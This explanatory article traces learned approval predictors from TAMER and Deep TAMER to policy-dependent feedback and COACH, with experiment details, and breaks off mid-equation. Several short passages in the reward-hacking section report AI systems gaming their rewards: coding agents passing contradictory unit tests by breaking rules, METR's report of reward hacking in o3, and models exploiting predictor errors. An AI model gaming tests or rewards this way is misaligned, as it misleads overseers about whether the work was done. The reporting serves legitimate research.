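# Replacing live human trainers with learned approval predictors, from Deep TAMER to language-model judges

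## Background: live trainers and the first approval predictor

Training by live approval teaches a computer program a task without defining good performance in code. A person watches the program act and presses one key for behaviour they like and another for behaviour they dislike, and a learning algorithm adjusts the program accordingly. An approval predictor is a model fitted to those key presses. It estimates how much the person would approve of an action, including actions they have never seen, so the program can use these estimates instead of the person's feedback. Researchers have made this substitution since 2008, first with simple linear models and later with neural networks and language models that stand in for human raters.

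Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn by trial and error from numerical scores. The program is called the agent. At each time step it is in some state, such as an arrangement of blocks on a Tetris board, and it takes an action, such as dropping the next piece into the leftmost column. Its policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. The trainer is the person who watches the agent and signals approval or disapproval. Feedback, written h, is the trainer's response as a number, which is positive for approval, negative for disapproval, and zero when the trainer stays silent.

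Feedback from a person is scarce. A trainer can comfortably judge one Tetris move every second or two, but many tasks run faster. In Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which a weak car rocks back and forth between two hills until it can climb one of them, the agent acts about seven times a second, too fast for anyone to comment on every action. Feedback also arrives late, because people need time to see an action, judge it and press a button. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) assumed that no trainer responds in under 0.2 seconds, based on reaction-time experiments by the psychologist William Hockley. Giving feedback takes effort too. Kessler Faulkner and Gutierrez tested a robot-teaching method that let people turn away to other tasks. People got 77.5% more work done than with the method's predecessor, and the robot received 48.5% less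 feedback with no loss in performance.

### Return, discounting and reward hacking

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function R(s, a), which assigns a number to action a in state s. The agent learns a policy that maximizes its return, the sum of present and future rewards. Later rewards are usually multiplied by powers of a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1, so the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now counts as 7.29. Researchers rarely set γ below 0.9 when rewards are programmed. With γ = 0, only the first term remains, and each action is judged solely by its immediate reward. This is called myopic optimization, and it can be useful. *MONA* (2025), a safety proposal from Google DeepMind, depends on it.

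Long-horizon training raises the problem of credit assignment. In checkers, for example, the only reward may come at the end of the game, and the algorithm then has to work out which of several dozen earlier moves deserve credit or blame.

An agent optimizes its score even when the score doesn't match what the designer intended. Reward hacking means getting a high score through behaviour that the designer would reject if they understood it. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) dates the recognition of reward hacking as a practical safety problem to 2016 and its formal definition to 2022. It also describes a recent test that gives coding agents unit tests that contradict the written specification, so an agent can pass them all only by breaking a rule. Reward hacking also occurs outside tests designed to provoke it. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) cites a report by the evaluation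 group METR of reward hacking in OpenAI's o3. Learned predictors of approval create another opportunity for reward hacking because they are estimated from limited data and make errors. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes how the model under training usually exploits these errors, so that predicted reward rises while the outputs become incoherent or undesirable.

### How TAMER works

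Before 2008, researchers who trained agents on human signals mostly passed the signal straight to a reinforcement learning algorithm as reward. In *TAMER* (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), Knox and Stone (2008) instead fitted a model to the signal. They assumed that the trainer has an internal function H(s, a), the approval the trainer would give to action a in state s, and had the agent learn an estimate of it, Ĥ(s, a), by ordinary regression. Each action that drew feedback is a data point, with features of the state and action as the input and the feedback h as the value to match. The agent ignores any score the task provides. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) calls this approach reward replacement, as opposed to adding a bonus to an existing reward.

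In its simplest form the algorithm is a short loop:

1. Read the feedback h that has arrived since the last time step.
2. If h is not zero, compute the error, h − Ĥ(s, a), for the action under judgement, and shift the model's weights a little in the direction that shrinks it. If h is zero, leave the model alone.
3. Observe the new state, compute Ĥ for every available action, and take the action with the highest value.
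4. Wait for the next time step and start again.

In Knox and Stone's linear models, Ĥ is a weighted sum of features, and step 2 adds (step size × error × feature value) to each weight.

Suppose that in some state Ĥ is 0.2 for action A and 0.1 for action B, and that the prediction for A depends on a single feature of value 1 that B does not share. The agent takes A, and the trainer dislikes it and sends −1. The error is −1 − 0.2 = −1.2, so with a step size of 0.5 the feature's weight falls by 0.6 and Ĥ for A drops to −0.4. B is still at 0.1, so the agent takes B the next time it is in this state. One signal was enough because the step size was large. Knox and Stone recommend considering a step size of 0.01 or less, and at 0.01 A would stay ahead of B until the ninth disapproval. Real models also share features between actions and states, so one signal changes many predictions at once. This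 lets a few hundred signals cover a board with more than 2²⁰⁰ possible arrangements, but it also means that feedback on one move can spoil the prediction for another.

The rule about silence determines what happens when the trainer leaves. A zero could mean that the action was neither good nor bad, that the trainer has looked away, or that the trainer has stopped because the agent already plays well enough. If the agent treated every silence as a score of zero, the trainer's absence would slowly erase what they had taught. Skipping the update avoids this but discards whatever a deliberate silence was meant to convey. In a later grid-world experiment, Knox and Stone updated the model at every step, whether or not the trainer gave feedback.

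The loop also contains no random experimentation. This is unusual, because most reinforcement learning agents must sometimes try actions that look inferior in order to discover better ones. Here, the trainer's disapproval lowers the predicted approval of the agent's preferred action until another action ranks highest, as in the example above. This fails when there are good actions the trainer doesn't know about, and Knox and Stone recommend choosing actions another way in that case.

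### The two assumptions

TAMER is myopic because it maximizes the approval predicted for the next action and gives no weight to later approval. Two assumptions justify this, and Knox, Glass and colleagues state them most plainly in *How humans teach agents*. The first is that the trainer already weighs long-term effects, so the trainer's feedback contains a full judgement of the action. The second is that the feedback is delayed only by the time it takes to form and communicate a judgement.

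Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009), in *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents*, point out that a checkers trainer may disapprove of a move that loses no piece because the trainer can see that it leads to a lost game. On this view, the trainer's feedback h already accounts for future consequences. It therefore resembles a noisy sample of the return, and adding up future values of h would count the same consequences twice. Knox, Glass and colleagues concede that the trainer may misunderstand the task or wrongly anticipate the agent's later behaviour.

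The second assumption narrows credit assignment from a whole game to a fraction of a second. In Tetris this nearly eliminates the problem, because the trainer can judge each placement while the next piece falls. For faster tasks, Knox and Stone spread each signal over recent actions in proportion to the probability that each one prompted it. In Mountain Car, they treated every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds as equally likely. With a new action every 0.15 seconds, a signal that arrives exactly at the end of a time step gives no credit to the step just finished, a quarter to the one before it, and three eighths to each of the two before that. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) later adapted delay weighting to a neural network.

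People sometimes violate the second assumption. Knox, Fasel and Stone give the example of a dog owner who shouts "No!" at a dog staring at a cupcake, in response to what the dog is about to do. They also cite a kitchen-task study by Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal in which 15 of 18 people rewarded objects that the agent had never touched, apparently to encourage it to use them. TAMER would credit such a signal to whatever the agent had just done. The experimenters dealt with this partly by telling Mountain Car trainers not to respond to future actions, and by having the trainers with an AI background drive the car themselves until they had a clear idea of a near-optimal route. Both measures are sensible, but they mean that the results come from trainers who had been coached towards the model's assumptions.

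Some evidence suggests that people's feedback works as a judgement of actions. Knox, Glass and colleagues told 27 people that they were teaching a Tetris agent and another 30 that they were critiquing a recording of one. The two groups gave feedback about equally often, and their agents played about equally well.

### When acting on Ĥ equals acting on H

A model trained on a few hundred signals with small steps will not reproduce the trainer's actual numbers. It does not have to. Knox and Stone ask only that the model put actions in the right order. For any state s and any two actions a₁ and a₂,

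Ĥ(s, a₁) > Ĥ(s, a₂) ⇔ H(s, a₁) > H(s, a₂).

If this holds, the action with the highest predicted approval also has the highest true approval, and the two policies are identical. The condition is slightly stricter than necessary, because the agent only ever takes the top-ranked action and errors further down the list don't affect its behaviour. Even a small error does affect it if it changes which action ranks first.

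The condition also assumes that there is one H to match, which Knox, Fasel and Stone doubt. They observed that trainers accept a set of policies as "good enough", and that this set can widen as the trainers get bored or narrow as the agent improves. These shifting standards are one reason TAMER uses a learning method that gives more weight to recent feedback.

Knox and Stone intended the model for use with the trainer present or absent. In a sense the predictor replaces the trainer from the start, because the agent always acts on Ĥ and never directly on h. When the trainer leaves, the action rule doesn't change, but the corrections stop, so the policy and any errors remaining in the model stay as they are.

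### Tetris and Mountain Car

In the Tetris experiment nine people trained agents, five of them well versed in artificial intelligence and four with no computer science background. An action was the final placement of a piece on a board 10 cells wide and 20 high. The model described each placement by how it changed 22 features, among them the column heights and the number of covered holes. Each person practised for two runs, and the third counted. By the third game the agents were clearing 65.89 lines per game on average. Knox and Stone set this beside published results for agents that had learned from the game's own score:

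| Method | Lines per game at game 3 | Lines per game at peak | Games to reach peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning (RRL-KBR) | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | about 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |
| Cross-entropy search (CE+RL) | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |

The agent learned quickly, though the count of three games leaves out the trainers' practice runs and their prior knowledge of Tetris. Agents that searched for a policy directly ended up thousands of times better, some of them with the same kind of features. Knox and Stone suspected that the cause was the constant step size, or a linear model too simple to express a trainer's approval. In 2010 they showed an improved version that played five to ten times better, by their own informal estimate in *Training a Tetris Agent via Interactive Shaping*,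 but it was still far behind the policy-search agents.

Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game, saying they did not think they could improve the agent further. From the sixth game on, most agents therefore used a frozen predictor, which made these games an early, unplanned test of replacing the live trainer. The agents kept playing at roughly the same level, and one cleared 809 lines in a single game.

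Averages over nine people hide how often the training fails. In a later Tetris experiment, Knox, Glass and colleagues froze each person's model at regular intervals and had it play 20 games alone. At the ninth interval, after 720 placements, 47 of 79 agents cleared more than 100 lines per game, while 23 cleared between zero and one. Only two cleared between 5 and 20. Sixty of the 79 people had a harder job because their agents sometimes took lower-ranked actions on purpose, so this failure rate doesn't apply to plain TAMER. Even so, the results are strikingly split, as a predictor of this kind tends either to get the important comparisons right or to be useless.

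Mountain Car tested the fast case. Nineteen people each trained three agents for 20 episodes, or attempts to reach the goal. Agents lost one point per time step. The study compared them with two versions of Sarsa(λ), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, one tuned for its total score after three episodes and the other for its total after 20. With each trainer's first run excluded as practice, the TAMER agents consistently beat the three-episode version. They beat the 20-episode version for five episodes, after which the two were comparable. The five best trainers' agents outperformed both versions throughout, and the five worst trainers' agents did somewhat worse than the 20-episode version. The advantage was smaller than in Tetris, as one would expect on a task where standard methods such as Sarsa(λ) already perform well. The four trainers without a computer science background did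 as well as the other fifteen or marginally better.

Larger groups have since trained TAMER agents. Li, Hung and Whiteson tested the method at the NEMO science museum in Amsterdam, where 561 visitors, 352 of them children, trained agents on a version of the Mario video game. Agents learned to play it from both adults' and children's feedback.

### What happens when the agent looks further ahead

In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) tested the choice of γ = 0 using the 19 approval models, one fitted to each Mountain Car trainer. They trained new agents for 4,000 episodes with each model as the reward function, at a range of discount factors. All 19 models produced the worst possible performance with γ = 1, in which the car never reached the goal within the limit of 400 steps, and 18 did so with γ = 0.99. Yet for all 19, predicted approval per episode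 was higher at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. By the definition given earlier, this is reward hacking of a very simple predictor.

The cause is that people tend to give more approval than disapproval. In earlier Tetris and Mountain Car studies, 45 of 46 trainers did so, including some whose agents could barely play. If a loop of actions earns an average of +0.5 per step, repeating it forever is worth about 50 at γ = 0.99 and infinitely much at γ = 1, whereas reaching the goal ends the episode and the approval. Knox and Stone call these loops positive circuits. When they watched agents trained on five of the models at γ = 1, every agent was going in circles.

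TAMER avoids this problem because it is myopic and only needs to rank the actions within each state correctly. Adding the same positive amount to every prediction leaves that ranking unchanged, so the agent behaves as before. The same change gives an agent that sums predictions over time an incentive never to finish. That kind of agent also needs the predictions to have the right magnitudes, which trainers do not choose carefully.

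All 19 trainers had worked with a myopic agent, and people may adapt their signals to the learner they are training. Knox and Stone therefore ran a second study with live trainers, each assigned at random to an agent with one of five discount factors (γ) in a small maze. In the 42 usable sessions, success again fell as γ rose, and the difference between γ = 0 and γ = 1 was large (p = 0.0006).

Looking ahead can work in some tasks, however. When Knox and Stone changed the maze so that an agent reaching the goal returned to the start and could keep receiving approval, agents with γ = 0.99 learned well. They also found evidence that such agents learn where the goal is and can find another way there when the usual path is blocked. A myopic agent learns only which step the trainer liked in each place, so its trainer has to teach the route step by step and teach it again when the route changes.

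## Deep TAMER: a neural network trained on 15 minutes of feedback

The first TAMER agents worked from short lists of numbers, such as the column heights in Tetris, but many tasks provide only images from a camera or screen. Warnell and colleagues designed Deep TAMER for these tasks. They released it in 2017, published it in 2018, and tested it on the Atari game Bowling.

In Deep TAMER, a state is the two most recent screens of the game, each a grayscale image of 160 × 160 pixels, for a total of 51,200 numbers. A linear model like Knox and Stone's needs a weight for each combination of pixel and action, more than 200,000 in this game, but a trainer gives only roughly 1,000 signals in a 15-minute session. A linear model also can't express relations between objects, because it only computes a weighted sum of pixel brightnesses, and whether a throw deserves approval depends on where the ball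 is relative to the pins.

A neural network can learn nonlinear relationships because it passes its inputs through several layers of weighted sums, with a simple nonlinear step after each. By 2017 such networks had learned to play many Atari games from the screen, but they learned from the game's own score and needed tens of millions of frames. Deep TAMER keeps TAMER's basic loop, in which the agent always takes the action with the highest predicted approval, but changes the model Ĥ that predicts approval and how that model learns from each key press.

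### Compressing the screen before the trainer arrives

Ĥ consists of an encoder f, which turns the 51,200 pixel values into 100 numbers, and a small network z, which turns those 100 numbers into a predicted approval for each action:

Ĥ(s, a) = z(f(s), a).

The encoder requires no feedback, so Warnell and colleagues trained it before anyone sat down to teach. They had an agent press buttons at random, collected the resulting screens, and used them to train an autoencoder. This is a pair of networks in which the encoder squeezes each state into 100 numbers and a decoder g, with the same structure in reverse, tries to rebuild the original state from them. Training adjusts both networks to minimize the average squared difference between the M original states and their reconstructions:

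(1/M) Σᵢ ‖sᵢ − g(f(sᵢ))‖².

If the decoder can redraw a screen from 100 numbers, those numbers must contain most of what was on it. After this stage, Deep TAMER uses only the encoder and keeps its 76,035 parameters fixed while the trainer gives feedback.

The small network has two layers of 16 units and one output for each of the game's four actions (do nothing, up, down and bowl). It has 100 × 16 + 16 × 16 + 16 × 4 = 1,920 connections, so the trainer's feedback has to set about 2,000 values instead of the roughly 78,000 in all of Ĥ. The error from feedback on one action enters the network only through that action's output, but all four actions share the earlier layers, so feedback on "up" also slightly changes the prediction for "down".

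This kind of pre-training has two weaknesses. The reconstruction error counts every pixel equally, so a ball a few pixels wide contributes little to it despite its importance to the game. The encoder also learns only from situations that random button presses can reach. This probably matters little in Bowling, where every throw happens in the same lane, but in a game with later levels, a good agent would soon reach screens unlike anything in the encoder's training data.

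### Dividing one signal among 76 actions

The game ran at about 20 steps a second, and the agent chose an action at every step. To decide which of these actions a key press refers to, Warnell and colleagues use Knox and Stone's method of weighting recent actions by an assumed distribution of the trainer's delay. For a step that began at time tˢ and ended at tᵉ, and a signal that arrived at tᶠ, the weight is the part of the delay distribution that the step covers:

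w = ∫ f_delay(t) dt, taken from tᶠ − tᵉ to tᶠ − tˢ.

Deep TAMER treated every feedback delay between 0.2 and 4 seconds as equally likely. That interval is 3.8 seconds long and a step lasts 0.05 seconds, so one signal applies to 3.8 / 0.05 = 76 steps, each with a weight of 0.05 / 3.8, or about 0.013. Steps less than 0.2 seconds or more than 4 seconds before the key press receive no weight. In Mountain Car, the same calculation had spread a signal over only three actions.

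The weight then multiplies the squared error of the prediction for that one action:

ℓ = w × [Ĥ(s, a) − h]².

Deep TAMER trains the network by stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small sample of actions with their signals and slightly adjusts every value in the network to reduce this loss.

Knox and Stone had handled fast tasks differently. Their algorithm made one prediction for the whole window, by adding up the predictions for the individual actions multiplied by their weights, and compared this total with the signal:

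ℓ = ½ × [h − Σⱼ wⱼ Ĥ(sⱼ, aⱼ)]².

Suppose a window holds two actions with a weight of 0.5 each, the trainer sends +1, and the model currently predicts 1.8 for one action and 0.2 for the other. The weighted total is 0.9 + 0.1 = 1, so TAMER's error is zero and the model doesn't change. Deep TAMER's loss is 0.5 × 0.8² + 0.5 × 0.8² = 0.64, and training pulls both predictions towards 1. TAMER's loss allows the prediction for one action to account for most of the approval, while Deep TAMER's compares the prediction for each action with the full signal. Warnell and colleagues hypothesize that this fits better with the idea that people judge individual actions, but they did not compare the two losses with everything else equal.

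The per-action loss looks reckless at first. If the trainer had a single action in mind, the other 75 have received a label that was never meant for them. Repetition repairs some of the damage. For a given action in a given state, the prediction that minimizes the loss is the weighted average of all the signals that have fallen on it:

Ĥ(s, a) = Σᵢ wᵢhᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ.

When the agent stands at a good spot for a throw, "bowl" leads to approval nearly every time, so its average is close to +1. "Up" moves the agent away, and bad throws often follow. If 6 of the 10 signals that fall on "up" are disapprovals, its average is −0.2, and it ranks below "bowl". "Do nothing" is harder to rank, because an agent that pauses briefly at the good spot and then throws well receives nearly the same approval for the pause as for the throw. Averaging can't separate two actions that always occur together, so the trainer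 has to separate them by showing disapproval when the agent stands idle.

### Using each signal many times

TAMER learned from each action only once. Deep TAMER stores every signal, along with all the actions to which it gives some weight, in what Warnell and colleagues call a feedback replay buffer. When a new signal arrives, the network updates on that signal alone, so that each key press affects the agent immediately. The network also updates every 10 steps on a batch formed by drawing several signals from the buffer at random and including every action stored with them.

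Trainers gave about one signal every 25 steps, or every 1.25 seconds. In 100 steps, the network therefore made about 4 updates from new signals and 10 from the buffer. At these rates, a 15-minute session of 18,000 steps produces 720 signals and roughly 2,500 updates. Each signal is paired with 76 actions, so the session also produces about 55,000 action-signal pairs. The signals' windows overlap so much that a typical action lies within three of them.

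Replay buffers were already common in deep reinforcement learning, mainly to keep training stable. Deep TAMER used one to get more out of scarce feedback. The buffer had no size limit, so an approval from the first minute was as likely to be sampled in a late batch as one from the fourteenth. Deep TAMER therefore gained more updates but lost some of TAMER's protection against trainers' shifting standards.

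### Nine trainers and a game of Bowling

In Atari Bowling, the player moves a figure up or down to choose where to release the ball, presses a button to bowl, and can make the ball spin up or down once during its roll. Scoring follows ordinary ten-pin bowling, except that there are no extra balls after the tenth frame, so the highest possible score is 270.

Nine people trained Deep TAMER agents. Each first played two full games of Bowling, which introduced them to the game and let Warnell and colleagues measure their skill. They then spent 10 minutes practising giving feedback to an agent and could ask the experimenter questions. The experimenter then reset the agent, and the recorded 15-minute session began. Nine trainers also followed the same procedure with the original TAMER, whose linear model took the same screens as input and had separate weights for each action.

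Two other agents learned from the game's score and had no trainer. Double DQN uses a network to estimate the return that will follow each action. A3C adjusts its policy using experience from several copies of the game at once, which numbered 16 in this experiment. Neither these two agents nor TAMER learned anything useful in 15 minutes. The Deep TAMER agents overtook the trainers' average score after about 7 minutes. By the end of the session, their average had passed that of a professional game tester whose results other researchers had used as a human benchmark. It had also passed the previous best result for a learning program on Bowling, which came from a network that started from human demonstrations. Six of the nine agents ended up playing better than their trainers, and the other three roughly matched theirs.

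Published score-based agents of that period had reached only 35 to 70 points in Bowling, even after days of training. Warnell and colleagues suspect that the game's score gives such agents too little to learn from.

An agent can outplay its trainer because judging a throw is easier than making one. A person who can't time the spin can still recognize a strike, and the agent can repeat the actions that earned approval with exact timing. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021), a survey that Warnell and Stone co-wrote, cites the result as support for the view that a trainer's ability at the task does not limit the agent's performance. It adds that the trainer's ability to give feedback might.

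Beating people who have played only two games is not very impressive, so the tester's score is a better standard. The 15 minutes do not include the trainer's practice session or the encoder's pre-training, and pre-training is an advantage that Double DQN and A3C did not have.

The comparison with TAMER shows that Deep TAMER works where a linear model on raw pixels fails, but it doesn't show which difference was responsible. Deep TAMER has a different encoder, a nonlinear network, a different loss and a different buffer, and the experiment changed all four at once. Warnell and colleagues attribute TAMER's failure to its linear model. They could have tested this directly by training a linear model on the same 100 encoded numbers.

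### Why the wider delay window worked better

Warnell and colleagues tested one component separately, the assumed distribution of delays. Eight people trained agents under a gamma distribution with parameters 2.0 and 0.28, which Knox and Stone had offered as an example. It peaks within the first half second and then falls quickly. Warnell and colleagues compared this group with the nine trainers who had used the uniform distribution, which the paper describes in this test as running from 0.28 to 4 seconds instead of from 0.2. The uniform distribution produced better agents.

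The reason is that the trainers tended to wait until they saw how many pins fell, so their feedback usually came 2 to 4 seconds after the throw or spin that decided the result. The gamma curve puts about 1% or less of its weight in that range, while the uniform distribution puts about 53% there. With the gamma curve, nearly all of the credit therefore went to whatever the agent was doing while the ball hit the pins, when its choices no longer mattered.

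These trainers mostly watched the consequences of an action and then judged them, whereas TAMER assumes that trainers foresee the consequences. The method still worked because the consequences appeared within four seconds, inside the window. If the result of an action took a minute to appear, a trainer who waited for it would give feedback with no weight on the action that caused it, and a window wide enough to include that action would cover 1,200 steps.

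Later work supports the concern about delays. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021), a survey, warns that performance can suffer greatly when the assumed delays differ from the trainer's real ones. *DQN-TAMER* (2018) reports that feedback can make an agent worse if the algorithm treats it as immediate, although its own algorithm still worked when the assumed delay distribution was somewhat wrong.

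### Credit for actions the trainer never judged

Even a well-chosen window assigns most of its credit to the wrong actions. Knox and Stone acknowledged a related problem in 2009. Their weights rest on the assumption that each signal has exactly one target. They said this would sometimes be false, but they expected little harm because the credit is spread over several recent actions.

In Bowling, a four-second window around a throw contains one or two decisions that matter and a long stretch when the ball is rolling and most button presses do nothing. Approval mistakenly assigned to those presses does little harm, because the choice of action in those states hardly affects the score.

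In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019) gave Deep TAMER a harder test, in which every action counts. They ran it in the block-building game Minecraft as a baseline for their own method. The agent could move forward, rotate left or rotate right, and each feedback signal applied equally to everything it had done between 0.2 and 2 seconds earlier. On a simple task, walking to a gold block in the middle of a room, Deep TAMER reached the target consistently after a few episodes, although it needed many signals before its behaviour changed. On the second task, patrolling the edge of the room clockwise, it sometimes got stuck turning left and right repeatedly.

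Arumugam and colleagues attribute the loop to overlapping windows. Suppose the agent turns left and the trainer disapproves. The agent then turns right, and the trainer approves. Because the left turn is still less than two seconds old, it receives the approval as well. A moment later, a disapproval meant for one turn is also applied to the other. The two predictions drift towards a common value, and a tiny difference between them then decides which turn the agent takes.

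In some trials, Deep TAMER also lost behaviour it had already learned and never recovered it. This evidence comes from a small experiment with three runs of the patrol task, in which two of the paper's authors were the trainers and had tuned the settings informally. However, the looping was observed directly, and the explanation fits how the loss function works.

More feedback does not necessarily remove misassigned credit, as it does ordinary noise. If a trainer presses the wrong key one time in ten, the average over many signals still favours the right action. But if an idle step always comes just before a good throw, or a left turn always just before a right one, the extra signals repeat the same mistake. Only a trainer who is still present can notice the resulting behaviour and correct it.

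Warnell and colleagues tested few settings and only one game, because each further comparison would have required more of people's time. They chose the size of the encoder, the number of screens in a state and other settings by intuition. In *CREW*, Zhang, Ji and Chen (2024) tested a version for continuous actions with 50 trainers. It did well on a simplified bowling game but had difficulty with more complex tasks. *GUIDE* (2024) uses the same version as a baseline.

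### Atari Bowling since 2017

Deep TAMER's lead over agents that learn from the score did not last. *Agent57* (2020) reports that its agent averaged 251 points in Bowling, well above the human reference score of 160.7, and lists 260 for MuZero, another score-based program. Such results at first required enormous amounts of play. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) gives Agent57 only 34 points after a billion frames and 240 after 90 billion, which is nearly 48 years of continuous play at the console's usual 60 frames a second. That paper's new agent, MEME, reached 262 in 200 million frames, or about 39 days.

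*Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow* (Clark, Evers and Hare, 2025) and *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) report more recent measurements, the latter for shorter training runs. The table compares some of their figures with those for Agent57.

| Method | Frames of play | Bowling score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 10 million | 29 | *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* |
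| MR.Q | 10 million | 59 | *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* |
| DreamerV3 | 10 million | 101 | *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* |
| DQN | 200 million | 30 | Clark and colleagues |
| BTR + RISE | 200 million | 31 | Clark and colleagues |
| DreamerV3 | 200 million | 250 | Clark and colleagues |
| MEME | 200 million | 265 | Clark and colleagues |
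| Agent57 | 1 billion | 34 | *Human-level Atari 200x faster* |
| Agent57 | 90 billion | 240 | *Human-level Atari 200x faster* |

The papers don't all use the same version of the game, so small differences between rows mean little. The large ones show that methods still score very differently in Bowling. Clark and colleagues' technique, RISE, raised the performance of an agent called BTR by 35.6% across the Atari games as a whole, but in Bowling BTR scored 31 with RISE and 47 without it.

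The best score-based agents now come within a few points of a perfect game in Bowling, so a high score no longer requires a human trainer. But Deep TAMER learned faster than DreamerV3. The average Deep TAMER agent outscored its professional tester in 15 minutes, while DreamerV3 had 101 points after 10 million frames (about 46 hours of play), still far below the human reference score.

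## Feedback that changes as the learner improves

TAMER and Deep TAMER both estimate a single function H(s, a), which makes sense only if a trainer would approve of an action as much late in training as early on. Zhang and colleagues explain that the algorithm treats feedback as a judgement against a fixed, ideal policy, regardless of the agent's own policy. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested this assumption in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* and found it false. Their trainers gave policy-dependent feedback, praising or punishing the same action depending on how well the learner already behaved.

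Several earlier studies had found hints of this. Trainers gave less feedback as training went on, but they might have just been tired. For a stronger test, people had to judge the same step after watching learners of different quality.

### The virtual dog experiment

MacGlashan and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow cell on a grid as fast as possible without crossing green cells. A "bad" dog walked straight through the green cells, an "alright" dog avoided them but took a detour, first left and then up, and a "good" dog took the shortest permitted route. Participants saw examples of all three and learned which kind of dog they had. After every step they set a slider between −50 and 50, with labels for praise, treats, scolding and a mild electric shock, and "Do Nothing" at zero.

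Each person trained the dog for three walks, but the dog ignored all feedback because the experimenters had programmed its behaviour in advance. On the first two walks the dog behaved badly, alright or well, depending on the group, and on the third it always behaved alright. The experimenters compared the feedback people gave on the first step of the third walk, when the dog did the same thing for everyone.

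| Group | First two walks | Mean feedback | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improving | Bad | 9.8 | 24 | 22.2 |
| Steady | Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Degrading | Good | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 |

Feedback was significantly positive in the improving group (p < 0.05) and significantly negative in the steady (p < 0.01) and degrading (p < 0.05) groups. The improving group differed from each of the others (p < 0.01 after correction for multiple comparisons), but the steady and degrading groups did not differ significantly. All three groups had sat through two walks, so fatigue can't explain why feedback was positive in one group and negative in the others.

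The spread is wide, though. At least half of the improving group gave 24 or more, yet the mean was only 9.8, so the rest must have averaged below zero. The experiment shows that the typical response shifts with the learner's past behaviour, but not that every trainer's does.

### What a regression makes of it

A model trained on squared error settles on the average signal, so if half of its signals come from people in the improving group and half from the steady group, the prediction approaches

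(9.8 − 18.3) / 2 = −4.25.

The average of −4.25 matches neither group. Its sign is also wrong for trainers of a bad dog, so the predictor would discourage a step that they wanted, on average, to encourage. Collecting more signals in the same proportions would only make the estimate of this average more precise.

The two groups were different people, but a single trainer could produce the same mixture if the agent improves during a session. Deep TAMER is more vulnerable to this than TAMER because it replays earlier signals from a buffer. If the trainer signals at a steady rate, a third of the signals being replayed at the end of a 15-minute session come from the first five minutes, when the trainer was judging a beginner.

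Freezing the predictor makes this worse, because nobody corrects its outdated predictions. If the agent keeps learning from the frozen predictor, its behaviour also moves further from the behaviour the trainer judged.

### Why praise should fade

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that people's feedback resembles the advantage, a standard quantity in reinforcement learning that measures how much better an action is than the agent's usual behaviour. The definition uses two expected returns. Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy. V(s) is the return if it follows its current policy from the start, which makes it the average of the Q values, weighted by the probability π(s, a) that the agent picks each action. The advantage is

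A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

Suppose there are two actions, a and b, and the agent picks a with probability p. If the choice in this state doesn't affect the Q values themselves, then

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − [p Q(s, a) + (1 − p) Q(s, b)] = (1 − p) [Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)].

If action a is worth 10 more than action b, its advantage is 9 when the agent picks it 10% of the time, 5 at 50%, and 0.1 at 99%. The action is as good as before, but the agent has less left to gain by choosing it. Under an optimal policy no action has a positive advantage, so a trainer of this kind would only stay silent or disapprove.

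The advantage can also change sign. MacGlashan and colleagues show this with three actions, which might be worth 0, 6 and 10. The middle action has an advantage of about 6 for an agent that nearly always takes the worst action, but about −4 for one that nearly always takes the best. Animal trainers are taught to work this way, praising a rough approximation at first and withholding praise once the animal can do better.

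With the same numbers, a predictor can also get the ranking wrong, and TAMER relies only on the ranking. Suppose the trainer gives the middle action 6 while the agent is still a beginner. The agent adopts it and later discovers the best action, which now gets a signal of only 10 − 6 = 4, so the stored signals rank the middle action first. A trainer who was still watching would soon disapprove if the agent went back to the middle action, but a predictor frozen at that point would keep the agent there permanently.

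At any single moment, subtracting V(s) doesn't change how the trainer ranks the actions in a state, because V(s) is the same for all of them. The error comes from pooling signals given at different times. Bahrpeyma extends the point beyond human feedback, arguing that any training signal defined relative to the learner's current competence is closer to an advantage than to a fixed reward.

The advantage doesn't perfectly match the feedback in the dog experiment. In the steady group, the dog did what it had done twice before, so the advantage of its first step was zero. Yet this group gave the harshest feedback of the three. Plausibly, people judge the dog partly against its recent behaviour and partly against the route they want, and lose patience when it ignores two rounds of correction.

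### COACH: changing the policy without a predictor

If feedback is already an advantage, the agent can use it directly. MacGlashan and colleagues call their algorithm COACH, for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. In an ordinary actor-critic method, one part of the program (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) estimates how much better or worse than expected each one turned out. COACH puts the trainer in the critic's place. Its policy has adjustable parameters θ, and each signal h changes them by

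Δθ = α × h × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a),

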